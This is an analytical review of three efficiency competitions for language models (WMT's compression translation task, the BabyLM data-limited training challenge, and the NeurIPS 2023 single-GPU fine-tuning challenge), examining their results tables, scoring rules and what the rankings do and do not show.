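The organisers' compressed baselines came from BitsAndBytes, a free library that quantises a model as it loads. These are the Czech→German results, with quality measured by XCOMET on a scale of 0 to 100:

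| System | Quality | Size | Tokens/s, batch of 1 | Tokens/s, batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed Aya Expanse 8B | 55.3 | 15.0 GB | 33.3 | 170.2 |
| BitsAndBytes, 8-bit | 55.6 | 8.5 GB | 12.3 | 196.4 |
| BitsAndBytes, 4-bit | 55.5 | 5.3 GB | 19.8 | 131.6 |
| LeanAya | 53.2 | 7.2 GB | 2.9 | 27.9 |
| AyaQ | 40.3 | 7.6 GB | 48.5 | 264.1 |
| Vicomtech, main entry | 31.1 | 2.9 GB | 68.3 | 366.5 |

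LeanAya had the best quality of any entry, but the 4-bit baseline was better, smaller and faster. LeanAya took almost nine hours to translate the test set one segment at a time. *Vicomtech@WMT 2025* (Ponce, Gete and Etchegoyhen, 2025) describes how Vicomtech used an evolutionary search to decide which layers to merge. The team's main entry also used distillation and 4-bit quantisation. It was less than a fifth of the original size, but its quality score fell by 24 points.

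Speeds in tokens per second overstate how much faster Vicomtech's entry was than the original model. At a batch size of 1, it produced tokens twice as fast but finished the test set only 1.5 times as fast (1,773 seconds against 2,659). Multiplying rate by time shows that it wrote about 37% more tokens for the same source text. Gaido and colleagues found 187 lines in its output that were at least twice as long as the source, compared with 83 for the original model. They did not measure memory use.

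### 2026: small losses down to four bits

The second year's reference translations were not yet available, so the organisers used two quality estimation metrics, which need no reference. The table shows Czech→German quality. Speeds are averages over the languages each team entered and include model loading time. A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.

| System | Size, GiB | Characters per second | CometKiwi (higher is better) | MetricX (lower is better) |
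|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed Gemma 3 12B | 22.74 | 735 | 56.26 | 6.31 |
| BitsAndBytes, 4-bit | 7.78 | 800 | 55.47 | 6.49 |
| TahomaMT, 8-bit | 10.72 | 5,591 | 56.24 | 6.42 |
| Athena Research Center, 4-bit | 6.64 | 3,543 | 56.11 | 6.42 |
| TahomaMT, 4-bit, best of four | 6.03 | 2,210 | 56.08 | 6.46 |
| Vicomtech, half of feed-forward units removed, 4-bit | 3.60 | 6,477 | 44.28 | 14.23 |
| Tokyo Metropolitan University, binary factors | 2.33 | 445 | 27.87 | 18.85 |
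| *Unconstrained:* Pare4Bit, Gemma 4 12B, 4-bit | 9.59 | 1,070 | 58.65 | 6.08 |
| *Unconstrained:* Tilde, distilled 8B model, 4-bit | 5.28 | 2,228 | 57.96 | 6.39 |

Whether 4-bit quantisation reduces measured translation quality depends on the metric. Gowda drew 4,000 random resamples of the 2025 test set and counted how often the original model scored higher than a 4-bit version. The original won in every resample under MetricX, in 73% under an older CometKiwi and in only 35% under XCOMET. He trusts MetricX most because its scores agreed well with human judgements in an earlier WMT contest, but nobody has yet judged the compressed models' translations by hand.

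The metrics diverge even more for Egyptian Arabic. One Vicomtech entry with a quarter of its feed-forward units removed scored 70.69 on CometKiwi, far above the original model's 61.51. The same entry scored worse than the original on CometKiwi in the other two languages and on MetricX in all three. As in the general task, part of the cause may be that CometKiwi's input doesn't specify the target language or dialect.

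In its published rules, WMT (2026) promised to measure GPU memory, but the findings give no figures because the organisers couldn't measure it consistently across different software. File size is a poor substitute. The SLICERS team removed eight of Gemma's 48 layers and 30% of the feed-forward units in the rest, then quantised the model to 4 bits, yet its package takes up 15.44 GiB. By a rough calculation, that is the size of the remaining parameters at 16 bits, so the program probably quantises them only on loading and may need much less GPU memory than the file size suggests.

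Both institutions that run the task, Microsoft and the Italian research institute FBK, also entered it. The organisers of the 2021 efficiency task did the same, and on a slide in *WMT 2021 Efficiency Shared Task* (Heafield, Zhu and Grundkiewicz, 2021) they introduced themselves as "Corruptly organizing while participating." The organisers publish their evaluation scripts, which makes favouritism easier to detect, but they also choose the machine, the metrics and the baselines.

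### How much of the speed came from compression

TahomaMT's 8-bit entry was 7.6 times as fast as the uncompressed baseline, but most of the speedup probably came from software. The organisers ran the baseline with Hugging Face's standard library, while TahomaMT used its own engine, written for speed. When Gowda ran the 8-bit and 16-bit models on that engine, the 8-bit model was only 1.36 times as fast. In vLLM the ratio was 1.21.

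The 8-bit BitsAndBytes baseline ran at 393 characters per second, about half the speed of the uncompressed model. Gowda and colleagues acknowledge that speed depends as much on the software as on the number of bits. An uncompressed baseline running in vLLM would have shown how much speed the entrants gained from compression.

Some timings were not comparable either, even though every entry ran on the same machine. TahomaMT's 8-bit system translated 354 characters per second at a batch size of 1. A variant that generated four translations of each passage and kept the best one reached 2,704, despite doing about four times the work. It must have been translating many passages at once, regardless of the batch size the organisers requested. The organisers suspect that other entries also ignored the requested batch size.

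### The limit on compression and the choice of starting model

The 2026 findings paper is subtitled "No Free Lunch at Extreme Compression". Four-bit quantisation reduced Gemma to about a quarter of its size with little or no measurable loss, but every constrained entry below 5 GiB lost a great deal of quality in Czech→German. Quantisation keeps an approximate value for every parameter, whereas heavy pruning and factorisation discard much of what the model has learned, and the teams' retraining didn't restore it.

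Retraining can also do harm. Gowda trained his 4-bit model further on texts from GlobalVoices, a news site. After 400 steps, its MetricX error had fallen from 4.28 to 4.12 on held-out GlobalVoices text but risen from 5.84 to 7.23 on the WMT test set.

Unconstrained entries lose quality more gradually as they shrink. *ESTS at WMT26* (2026) describes systems built from GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, by removing the experts that translation used least. Removing more experts shrank the Arabic system from 6.33 to 5.74 and then 5.15 GiB, and lowered its CometKiwi score from 62.0 to 60.8 and then 56.8.

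The limit of about 6 GiB applies to Gemma 3 12B and the methods that teams tried on it. Tilde's 5.28 GiB distilled model scored higher on CometKiwi than uncompressed Gemma 3, after extensive training on Czech and German. No team entered a plain 2-bit or 3-bit version of Gemma, so the results don't cover the range between 4-bit quantisation and the more drastic methods.

Pare4Bit entered both tracks, so its two entries can be compared to see the effect of changing the starting model. Its constrained entry was a 4-bit Gemma 3. For the unconstrained track, it used vLLM to run a 4-bit version of the newer Gemma 4 12B, which had been trained with quantisation in mind. CometKiwi scores rose by 1.9 points in German, 2.6 in Chinese and 8.1 in Arabic, and MetricX scores were also better for the newer model in all three languages. These gains are much larger than the differences among the good constrained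 entries.

For someone who needs a small translation system, choosing a better model therefore helped more than refining the compression. A contest without a fixed starting model would mostly have rewarded the choice of model. Fixing the model makes the compression methods easier to compare, although entries still differ in software and retraining. The unconstrained results can't show how much quality Pare4Bit lost through compression, because the organisers published no score for the uncompressed Gemma 4.

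### Why there is no single winner

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto frontier. Among the seven constrained-track systems in the 2026 table, comparing size, speed and CometKiwi score gives this result:

- The 4-bit BitsAndBytes baseline is dominated, since Athena's system is smaller, faster and better.
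- TahomaMT's 8-bit system has the best quality of the compressed systems and is faster than all but Vicomtech's.
- Athena's system is smaller than that one, and both faster and slightly better than TahomaMT's 4-bit system.
- TahomaMT's 4-bit system is smaller than Athena's.
- Vicomtech's system is the fastest, and Tokyo's is the smallest.
- Uncompressed Gemma stays on the frontier because its score is 0.02 points above TahomaMT's 8-bit system, a difference far too small to matter.

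Six of the seven systems are on the frontier, including one whose translations are nearly useless. To rank them, a user has to decide how much quality to give up for a smaller file. If we ignore speed and subtract a fixed number of CometKiwi points per GiB, TahomaMT's 4-bit system comes first at any rate between 0.05 and 4.9 points. Vicomtech's system overtakes it at higher rates, and Athena's does at rates just below the range. (The official size of TahomaMT's system apparently leaves out the 0.42 GB model that selects the best of four translations. Including that model narrows the range to between 0.14 and 4.2 points.) A user who mainly needs speed would choose TahomaMT's 8-bit system instead.

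### Costs that leaderboards leave out

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, use economics to explain why an ordinary leaderboard is a poor guide for people like these. They treat both the leaderboard and the user as consumers who get benefit, or "utility", from a model. The leaderboard's utility depends only on the model's rank, while a user's also depends on what the model costs to run. A model can therefore rank first and be useless to someone who can't afford to run it.

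Ethayarajh and Jurafsky identify two further differences between what benefits users and what leaderboards reward. Users benefit from any gain in accuracy, but a gain counts on a leaderboard only if it changes a model's rank. If simple systems score 78% and 81% and a large one scores 92%, nobody gets credit for building a light model that scores 85%, though many users might want one. Users also benefit from models that are fair and cope with unfamiliar input, which a score on one test set doesn't measure. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to require figures for size, speed and energy use, and to let users filter and re-rank the models with their own weights. They propose this instead of a better single ranking because users have different needs.

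The compression task goes a long way towards this by publishing size and speed beside quality. A light system that scores 85% would have a place on its frontier. But the organisers have not published figures for GPU memory, energy use or the computation that teams used for compression and retraining. They also report little about robustness beyond the 2025 count of overlong translations. An earlier contest in the series compared monetary costs as well. *Neural Machine Translation Speed*, its results page, lists rented GPUs at $3.05 an hour and a 36-core processor at $2.70, and finds GPUs cheaper for translating text in bulk.

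### Whether the results hold on other machines

A model's file size is the same on any machine, and its quality should change little. *HoliBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing models on different devices, found that four image-and-text models had stable accuracy across four platforms. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) also found 8-bit floating-point quantisation essentially lossless across a broad set of benchmarks, so this second finding isn't limited to translation with Gemma.

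Speed depends much more on the hardware. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects published timings and explains most of them by what limits the GPU. With a batch size of 1, the GPU must read every parameter from memory to produce each token, so storing parameters in fewer bits saves time. With a batch size of 256, each read serves 256 texts, and the multiplications become the bottleneck. On an H100, 4-bit quantisation sped up Gemma 3 12B by a factor of 1.37 at a batch size of 1 but only 1.02 at 256.

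The 2026 speed ranking might not hold on the 2025 machine. TahomaMT's 8-bit system relies on the H100 to multiply 8-bit floating-point numbers directly. According to Kadvani and colleagues, vLLM can't do this on GPUs of the A100's generation, where it uses the 8-bit format only for storage.

*HoliBench* reports that quantising the small model Qwen3-4B to 4 bits with BitsAndBytes cut its response time by 54% on an RTX 3070 but increased it by 48% on an RTX A5000, a GPU of the same generation, apparently because the library is less well optimised for professional cards. The hardware also affected which software was faster. vLLM was faster than Hugging Face's library for every model on the A5000, but slower for all models with two billion or more parameters on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and other devices.

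WMT says the task is meant to make language models usable where computing resources are limited, but an H100 with 80 GB of memory can run the original Gemma without compression. Neither the original nor TahomaMT's plain 4-bit version, which Gowda measured at 9.7 GB, would fit in the 8 GB of an RTX 3070. Because entrants submit complete systems, the organisers could also run them on a smaller GPU, though some would need different software.

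## BabyLM: a fixed amount of training text

In WMT's compression task, constrained teams all start from the same trained model. In BabyLM, which began in 2023, teams instead train a language model from scratch on a limited amount of text, roughly as much language as a child encounters while growing up. In their report on the first contest, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate that a child encounters two to seven million words a year. That makes 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, which they rounded up to 100 million. By comparison, Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

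The organisers want to build better models of how people acquire language, to find training methods that need less data, and to let university groups do research that usually requires a large company's money. The first contest had three tracks:

- Strict entrants trained on the organisers' corpus of 100 million words.
- Strict-Small entrants used a 10-million-word sample of it, about what a child hears in the first two to five years.
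- Loose entrants could add unlimited non-linguistic data, such as images or music, to 100 million words.

More than half of the corpus was transcribed or scripted speech, but film subtitles made up 31% of the total and only 5% was speech addressed to children. In 2024 the organisers raised the share of child–caregiver conversation to 29% after learning that the main archive of such recordings contained more material than they had used.

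### How the scoring works

Half of the 2023 score came from BLiMP and a supplement to it. Both consist of pairs of nearly identical texts, only one of which is acceptable. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable text a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. One group of items in the supplement tests pronouns in dialogue. If one speaker asks "Can I go outside?", a reply beginning with "You" should be more probable than one beginning with "I", because the speaker has changed.

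Another 30% came from GLUE and SuperGLUE, collections of tasks such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The small models scored at or below chance on these tasks without further training, so each model first trained on labelled examples of the task, which the organisers didn't count towards the word limit.

The remaining 20% came from MSGS, which tests what kind of rule a model tends to learn. In one task, the training examples include "The big dog barked", labelled 1, and "A dog barked", labelled 0. The label could depend on the adjective or on the word "the". The test uses sentences such as "A big dog barked", for which the two rules give different labels. A model that always follows the grammatical rule (the adjective) scores 1, and one that always follows the superficial rule (the word "the") scores −1.

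### 2023: a small model ahead of Llama 2

Thirty-one teams submitted 162 models. ELC-BERT won both the Strict and Strict-Small tracks. Like BERT, it learns by filling in hidden words, and each of its layers receives a weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. It builds on LTG-BERT, which combines several earlier improvements to the Transformer and probably contributed more to its wins than the weighted sums did.

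| System | Training text | BLiMP | Supplement | GLUE | MSGS | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, Strict | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Best baseline, Strict | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| ELC-BERT, Strict-Small | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Best baseline, Strict-Small | 10 million words | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
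| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |

ELC-BERT's lead over Llama 2 depends entirely on MSGS. Its 0.21 advantage on that test, weighted at 20%, adds 0.042 to its total, which is more than its overall lead of 0.03. Llama 2 was slightly ahead on the other 80% of the score, even though it had only a few examples in its prompt for the GLUE tasks, while the entrants' models trained on them. The organisers chose the weights by judgement and checked that other reasonable weights would have produced the same track winners, but that check doesn't cover the comparison with Llama 2.

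The margin over the baselines is also hard to interpret. The baselines were standard architectures that went through the corpus 20 times. ELC-BERT, the winner, went through the 100-million-word corpus more than 450 times and the 10-million-word corpus more than 2,000 times. The rules permitted this because repeated text didn't count toward the limit. Warstadt and colleagues had justified the rule partly with evidence that people replay some of their experiences in memory. After the contest they wrote that hundreds of passes were not cognitively plausible and did nothing to make the research affordable. By their estimate, ELC-BERT had processed about as much text as the original BERT, whose training set was more than 30 times as large.

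The most popular idea, used by 13 teams, was curriculum learning, which presents easy text before hard text. It seldom helped.

### 2024: better entries and more computation

In the second year, teams could assemble their own corpora within the word limits, and a Multimodal track that included images replaced the Loose track. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, report that GPT-BERT won both text tracks, averaging 75.7 on Strict against 64.8 for the best baseline, and 70.4 on Strict-Small against 61.6.

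GPT-BERT trains a single network in two ways. In masked training, used for models such as BERT, the network predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. In causal training, used for models such as GPT, it predicts the next word from the words before it. The two methods normally make their predictions at different positions in the network's output, so GPT-BERT shifts the masked predictions by one position to line them up with the causal ones. Its developers found that one part causal to seven parts masked training worked well.

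The 10.9-point margin on Strict probably exaggerates the improvement over the previous year. The baseline used LTG-BERT, the design behind the 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, but the organisers had trouble keeping its training stable. The baseline scored 69.2 on BLiMP, while ELC-BERT had scored 85 in 2023. The corpus had changed, but a 16-point gap suggests that the baseline fell far short of what the design could achieve.

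EWoK, a hidden test that the organisers released two weeks before the deadline, measured knowledge of the everyday world. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the best reached 58.4%. Many teams with masked models had at first reported 60% to 70%. The scoring software gave a fixed answer whenever a model gave both texts the same probability, and that answer was evidently right too often. When the organisers broke ties at random, most of these scores fell to between 50% and 60%. None of the three teams in the Multimodal track beat its baselines, so the organisers named no winner for that track.

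Hu and colleagues also examined whether the best entries had simply used more computation. Their regression predicted a model's average score from the logarithm of its training computation, its architecture and its track, allowing for differences between teams. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm was associated with 2.7 more points (p < 0.01). A tenfold increase in computation therefore corresponds to 2.7 points if the logarithm was base 10, or 6.2 points if it was natural. Teams with more hardware may also have had more time or experience, so the relationship may be only partly causal. The organisers still considered it strong enough to change the rules.

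### Ten passes and a hundred passes

The amount of text a model processes in training is the corpus size times the number of passes, or epochs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A GPT-BERT that the organisers later trained had about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens in ten passes over the Strict corpus, so it needed about 6 × 120 million × 1.6 billion, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸, operations.

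| Distinct words | Passes | Total words processed | Years of listening at 7 million words a year | Operations for a model of this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10 | 1 billion | 143 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 100 million | 100 | 10 billion | 1,429 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 100 million | 450 | 45 billion | 6,429 | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ |

Under the original rules, all three rows would have counted as training on 100 million words.

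*BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the call for the third contest, introduced a limit on how many words a model could process in training, counting repeats. The limit was 100 million words for Strict-Small models and a billion for models in the other tracks, which allows ten passes over a full-sized corpus. The organisers, who now included Lucas Charpentier, a co-author of both winning systems, argued that children don't experience the same input tens or hundreds of times, and that unlimited passes favoured well-funded groups.

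BabyLM's organizers deliberately set no limit on computation. Counting operations is harder than counting words and might discourage teams, and by some estimates BabyLM models probably use less computation than a child's brain. A team can still train a larger model, use more computation per word, or run dozens of trials and submit the best. The call acknowledges that well-funded groups can afford more trials, but argues that other groups will at least be able to reproduce the resulting training methods.

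### 2025: winners below the baseline

The third contest gave separate prizes for performance on language tasks and for "human-likeness". One human-likeness test uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a word. People tend to read surprising words more slowly, so the test measures how well a model's surprisals predict human reading times. Another test compares the order in which a model learns words during training with the ages at which children learn them. For this, teams had to submit copies of their models from different stages of training.

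The baselines were GPT-2 and versions of GPT-BERT, all trained under the new limit. A new Interaction track let a larger model act as a teacher. These are the results that Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report:

| Track | Measure | Winner | Winner's score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Language tasks | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | 63.0 |
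| Strict | Human-likeness | CLASS-IT | 20.4 | 26.5 |
| Strict-Small | Language tasks | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Strict-Small | Human-likeness | MoEP | 31.5 | 19.8 |
| Interaction | Language tasks | BLM | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Interaction | Human-likeness | BLM | 20.8 | 20.4 |

Neither Strict winner beat last year's design. The best baseline is a demanding standard, since it is the highest of the seven baseline scores the organisers published for each measure. But in both cases, five of the seven were higher than the winner's score. Each winner was also the best of only four teams that took part in Strict.

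Models also ranked differently on the two measures. AMLM-Hard-Decay, which concentrates its training on words it predicts poorly, had the best language score in Strict-Small, but its human-likeness score of 8.4 was below every baseline in the track. MoEP scored higher on human-likeness than any Strict model despite its smaller corpus, largely because of the word-learning test.

Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computation and score in Strict or Strict-Small, and concluded that some methods do better for reasons other than the computation they use. This is plausible, and GPT-BERT's continued strength after only ten passes supports it. But the lack of a strong correlation is weak evidence, because the two tracks had only 22 models and the cap on passes narrows the range of computation, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Some of the figures, which teams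 reported themselves, also look wrong. The organisers' plot for Strict-Small extends down to around 10⁵ operations, too few for a model of this kind to process a single word, so some teams probably used different units.

### 2026: three languages and partial results

In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) kept the cap and added a track for models trained on English, Dutch and Chinese. The track's data come from *BabyBabelLM* (2026), a collection for 45 languages. Words carry different amounts of information in different languages, so the organisers adjust the word counts by how many bytes each language needs to express the same content. Dutch needs about 5% more bytes than English.

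The organisers folded the Multimodal and Interaction tracks, which few teams had entered, into Strict and Strict-Small. No multimodal entry had beaten the baselines, and no interactive entry had outperformed the Strict models. The organisers also removed toxic material from the corpus after researchers found that the corpus contained a higher proportion of hateful sentences than the training data of larger models such as BERT.

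The 2026 scores published in entrants' papers come from the leaderboard at different dates, so they don't amount to a final ranking. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) gives Strict-Small scores from 21 July:

| Model | Parameters | BLiMP | GLUE | Average of seven language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | 124 million | 65.23 | 63.80 | 48.99 |
| GPT-BERT baseline, mostly causal | 31 million | 71.66 | 65.13 | 35.64 |
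| Looped GPT-BERT | 12 million | 71.19 | 62.55 | 48.48 |

GPT-BERT leads on both tests shown, but it appears to be by far the worst overall because it had no scores for three of the seven tasks. Its average comes to 35.64 only if we count those three as zeros. On the four tasks that both baselines completed, GPT-BERT averages 62.4 and GPT-2 59.2. In a related contest, described in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), the winner of the cognitive modelling track came 17th of 18 overall because it had zeros in the other two categories.

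In the Strict track, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a model that beat GPT-2 on eight of nine benchmarks. The paper notes that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its architecture, because its models had 123 to 304 million parameters against the baseline's 98 million and were trained with a different algorithm. Its EWoK score of 59.54 was the highest on the Strict leaderboard at the time, but it was less than ten points above random guessing.

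### What the word limit measures

BabyLM is good evidence about data efficiency when a team changes one thing and keeps the rest of the training the same. The 2023 Loose winner, for example, joined passages from different contexts into new training samples, using each passage 40 times. This worked better than training on the original samples 40 times. Both versions used the same words and the same number of passes, so the recombination probably caused the improvement.

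Comparisons between teams are less clear, because teams can vary so much else within the word limit. *Qwenfant* (2026) describes a multilingual entry whose developers made the model about four times larger than the default. They also summarised some of their training text to less than a third of its length, which left room for more within the limit.

The words can also come from a model trained on far more data. In 2024 some teams had GPT-4 write stories or paraphrases for their training sets, and only the length of that text counted towards the limit. The 2025 call explicitly allowed teams to generate their 100 million words by distilling another model. The 2026 rules let teams use an approved teacher model, whose text counts towards the limit but whose own training data doesn't. A team may copy the teacher's output probabilities only if it also counts the teacher's training words. A good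 score from such an entry shows that 100 million well-chosen words can be enough, but choosing or writing them may have required a model trained on trillions of words.

It is also uncertain whether methods that work with 100 million words would help developers who have trillions. The organisers hope some will, but the contest doesn't test this.

### From language models to children

If a model learns a grammatical rule from 100 million words, then a learner can extract that rule from that much text without having it built in. This matters to linguists, who have long debated how much grammar children could learn from what they hear. But the result doesn't show that children learn the rule the same way. BabyLM models receive written words, already separated, and even under the cap they can process each one ten times. Children have to find the words in a stream of sound, but they can also see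 what people are talking about and get responses when they speak.

The best 2023 model scored only about three points below people on BLiMP, and Warstadt and colleagues expected models to reach human level within a few years. They had some sympathy with the objection that high BLiMP scores may not reflect human-level competence. But they replied that BLiMP copies the paired sentences linguists use to study grammatical knowledge, so near-human scores reflect real grammatical generalisations. This is a reasonable defence of the claim about grammar, but it doesn't extend to how the models acquired that grammar or to the rest of language. A prize-winning paper from the 2023 contest found that models with better benchmark scores were no better at predicting human reading behaviour. A 2025 paper found that models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children in recognising when a speaker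 breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, such as being relevant.

The organisers have responded by making the conditions and tests more like human learning, with more child-directed speech, the cap on repetition and the human-likeness measures. Scores on those measures can also mislead. The word-learning test gives a model zero if its learning order has no statistically significant relationship to children's. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, one entry scored zero and the GPT-2 baseline scored −11.58, because GPT-2 tended to learn words in the opposite order to children. The entry therefore beat the baseline by more than 11 points without reliably learning words in the order children do.

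## The NeurIPS efficiency challenge: one model, one GPU, one day

Unlike BabyLM, which limits the text a model learns from, the 2023 Large Language Model Efficiency Challenge at the machine learning conference NeurIPS limited hardware and time. Teams had at most 24 hours on one graphics card to fine-tune an existing open model, which means training it further on examples of the answers they wanted. The contest ran from July to October, and 182 teams made 225 submissions. The organisers' analysis, *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues, 2025), found that good results on the public tasks were a poor predictor of results on tasks the teams had not seen.

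The challenge had two tracks, one for the RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, and one for the A100, a data-centre card with 40 GB. Under the rules on the LLM Efficiency Challenge website, the starting model had to come from an approved list, which included Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen and older models such as BERT, and it could not already have been trained to follow instructions. Teams could use any open dataset but no text from ChatGPT, and any model they used to generate training data had to be on the same list.

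Teams submitted software, and the organisers ran it. The organisers also reran the training of the leading entries to check that they had kept to the time limit and the data rules, whereas EvaHan's organisers largely had to trust the teams. Running the entries took a lot of work because more than half failed to build, mostly because they didn't specify which versions of other software they needed, and the organisers repaired many of them by hand.

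### Public tasks, hidden tasks and win rates

Yang and Saroufim list six public tasks and four hidden ones in *LLM efficiency challenge*. The public tasks included exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and news summaries (CNN/DailyMail). The hidden ones were moral judgements (ETHICS), competition mathematics (MATH), summaries of chats (SAMSum) and a test of whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations (corr2cause). The organisers called these "open" and "closed" evaluations, terms unrelated to open and closed tracks. All four hidden tasks were already published benchmarks, and the organisers concealed only which ones they would use, so some of the questions could still have been in a base model's pretraining data.

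For each task, the organisers calculated a model's mean win rate, the share of rival models it beat, averaged over the task's measures. If w₁ to wₙ are the win rates on n tasks, then

score = (w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ)^(1/n),

final score = ⅓ × public score + ⅔ × hidden score.

Jindal, Rajpoot and Parikh (2024), in *Birbal*, describe the winning entry in the 4090 track. They give the top three teams' win rates on each hidden task and their overall scores:

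| Entry | Base model | SAMSum | corr2cause | MATH | ETHICS | Hidden score | Public score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birbal, 1st | Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 2nd | Qwen-14B | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 3rd | Mistral-7B | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

Birbal's hidden score is (0.38 × 0.87 × 0.75 × 0.55)^(1/4) = 0.61. Because the formula multiplies the win rates, a very low win rate on one task pulls the whole score down. The third-placed entry got no answers right on GSM8K or on BIG-bench, another public task. Mistral-7B without fine-tuning gets about 30% on both, so the zeros probably came from a fault in the software or the answer format.

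Birbal would have won under any weighting that gave the public tasks less than about 72% of the total. Second and third place depended more on the organisers' choice of weighting, and would have swapped if the public tasks had counted for less than 26%.

Jindal and colleagues report a 35% performance improvement over the runner-up. This figure is a ratio of win-rate scores and doesn't mean that Birbal answered 35% more questions correctly. On MMLU, the runner-up answered 69% of questions correctly and Birbal 63%.

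### Fitting a large model onto one card

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every parameter. A typical training program stores two bytes for each parameter, two for its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and eight for running averages of past gradients. At 12 bytes per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters needs 84 GB, more than either card had.

Most teams therefore used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which later became standard among EvaHan's 2026 entrants. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. For a matrix with d rows and k columns, a rank of r means training r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged at the start of training.

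Park, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge*, used a rank of 4 on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. One of that model's attention matrices measures 8,192 by 8,192:

- Parameters in the full matrix: 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864
- Parameters to train: 4 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 65,536, or about 0.1% as many

In each layer, they also adapted one 28,672 by 8,192 feed-forward matrix, which added 147,456 parameters. The adapters across all 80 layers total 17 million parameters, matching the team's reported number, or 0.025% of the model.

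The fixed parameters still have to be in memory, and 70 billion of them take up 140 GB at 16 bits each. QLoRA, a quantised version of the method, stores them at 4 bits, which takes about 35 GB. The program converts each matrix back to 16 bits when it needs it and keeps B and A at 16 bits throughout training. Park and colleagues fitted the training into 39.56 GB and finished in about 17 hours. In their tests, reducing the rank from 64 to 4 saved almost 5 GB without increasing training loss. Flash Attention 2, a more efficient way of computing attention, saved 21 GB and nearly halved the training time.

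The entry fitted the biggest model onto the GPU but came 7th of 33 on the public tasks and 11th of 17 on the hidden ones, which the team blames partly on metrics with no recorded value.

Both winners used smaller models. Jindal and colleagues chose Mistral-7B over Qwen-14B to train on more examples in the time available, and used QLoRA with a rank of 128. The A100 winner came from the Chinese company Percent Technology (百分点科技), whose slides show Qwen-14B with a rank of 8. Qwen-14B needs about 28 GB at 16 bits, so it fits on a 40 GB card without quantisation but not on a 24 GB one. Xebia's *Winning Recipe for Finetuning LLMs* confirms that Percent Technology didn't quantise the model.

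### How the winners chose their data

Saroufim and colleagues report that the leading teams all relied on established open-source libraries and put most of their effort into settings and data. Birbal's training set had about 200,000 examples, half of them from Natural Instructions, a collection of more than 1,600 tasks with written instructions. The team selected that half as follows:

1. They removed tasks in other languages and types they considered unhelpful, such as tagging parts of speech. This left 463 tasks.
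2. They sorted these by hand into tasks with one exact answer and tasks that require a written response.
3. They tested untuned Mistral-7B on all of them.
4. For exact-answer tasks, they dropped those the model did worst on, as probably too hard to learn in a day, and sampled the rest more heavily where accuracy was lower.
5. For written responses, they took 40% of the examples on which the model scored worst and 10% of the others.

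The team also built sets of 400,000 and 700,000 examples. Twenty-four hours allowed three passes over the smallest set, two over the middle one and one over the largest. Only the smallest got through the public stage. After the contest, Jindal and colleagues tested all three on both groups of tasks. These averages are calculated from their accuracy figures, leaving out the summaries and counting the five parts of ETHICS separately:

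| Model | Five public tasks | Seven hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untuned | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| 200,000 examples | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| 400,000 examples | 53.8% | 55.7% |
| 700,000 examples | 53.0% | 56.0% |

The averages don't support Jindal and colleagues' conclusion that more data improved results on the hidden tasks. The smallest dataset had the best average on both groups of tasks, though by margins that could be chance. The paper bases its conclusion on the largest dataset scoring best on more of the hidden measures than any other.

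Fine-tuning therefore raised Birbal's average by about two points on the public tasks and six on the hidden ones. It is unknown how much of that gain came from careful data selection, because the team built all three sets in much the same way and did not train on a random sample for comparison. The third-placed entry also started from Mistral-7B and had a lower hidden score. This is consistent with data having made the difference, but the two teams may have differed in other ways.

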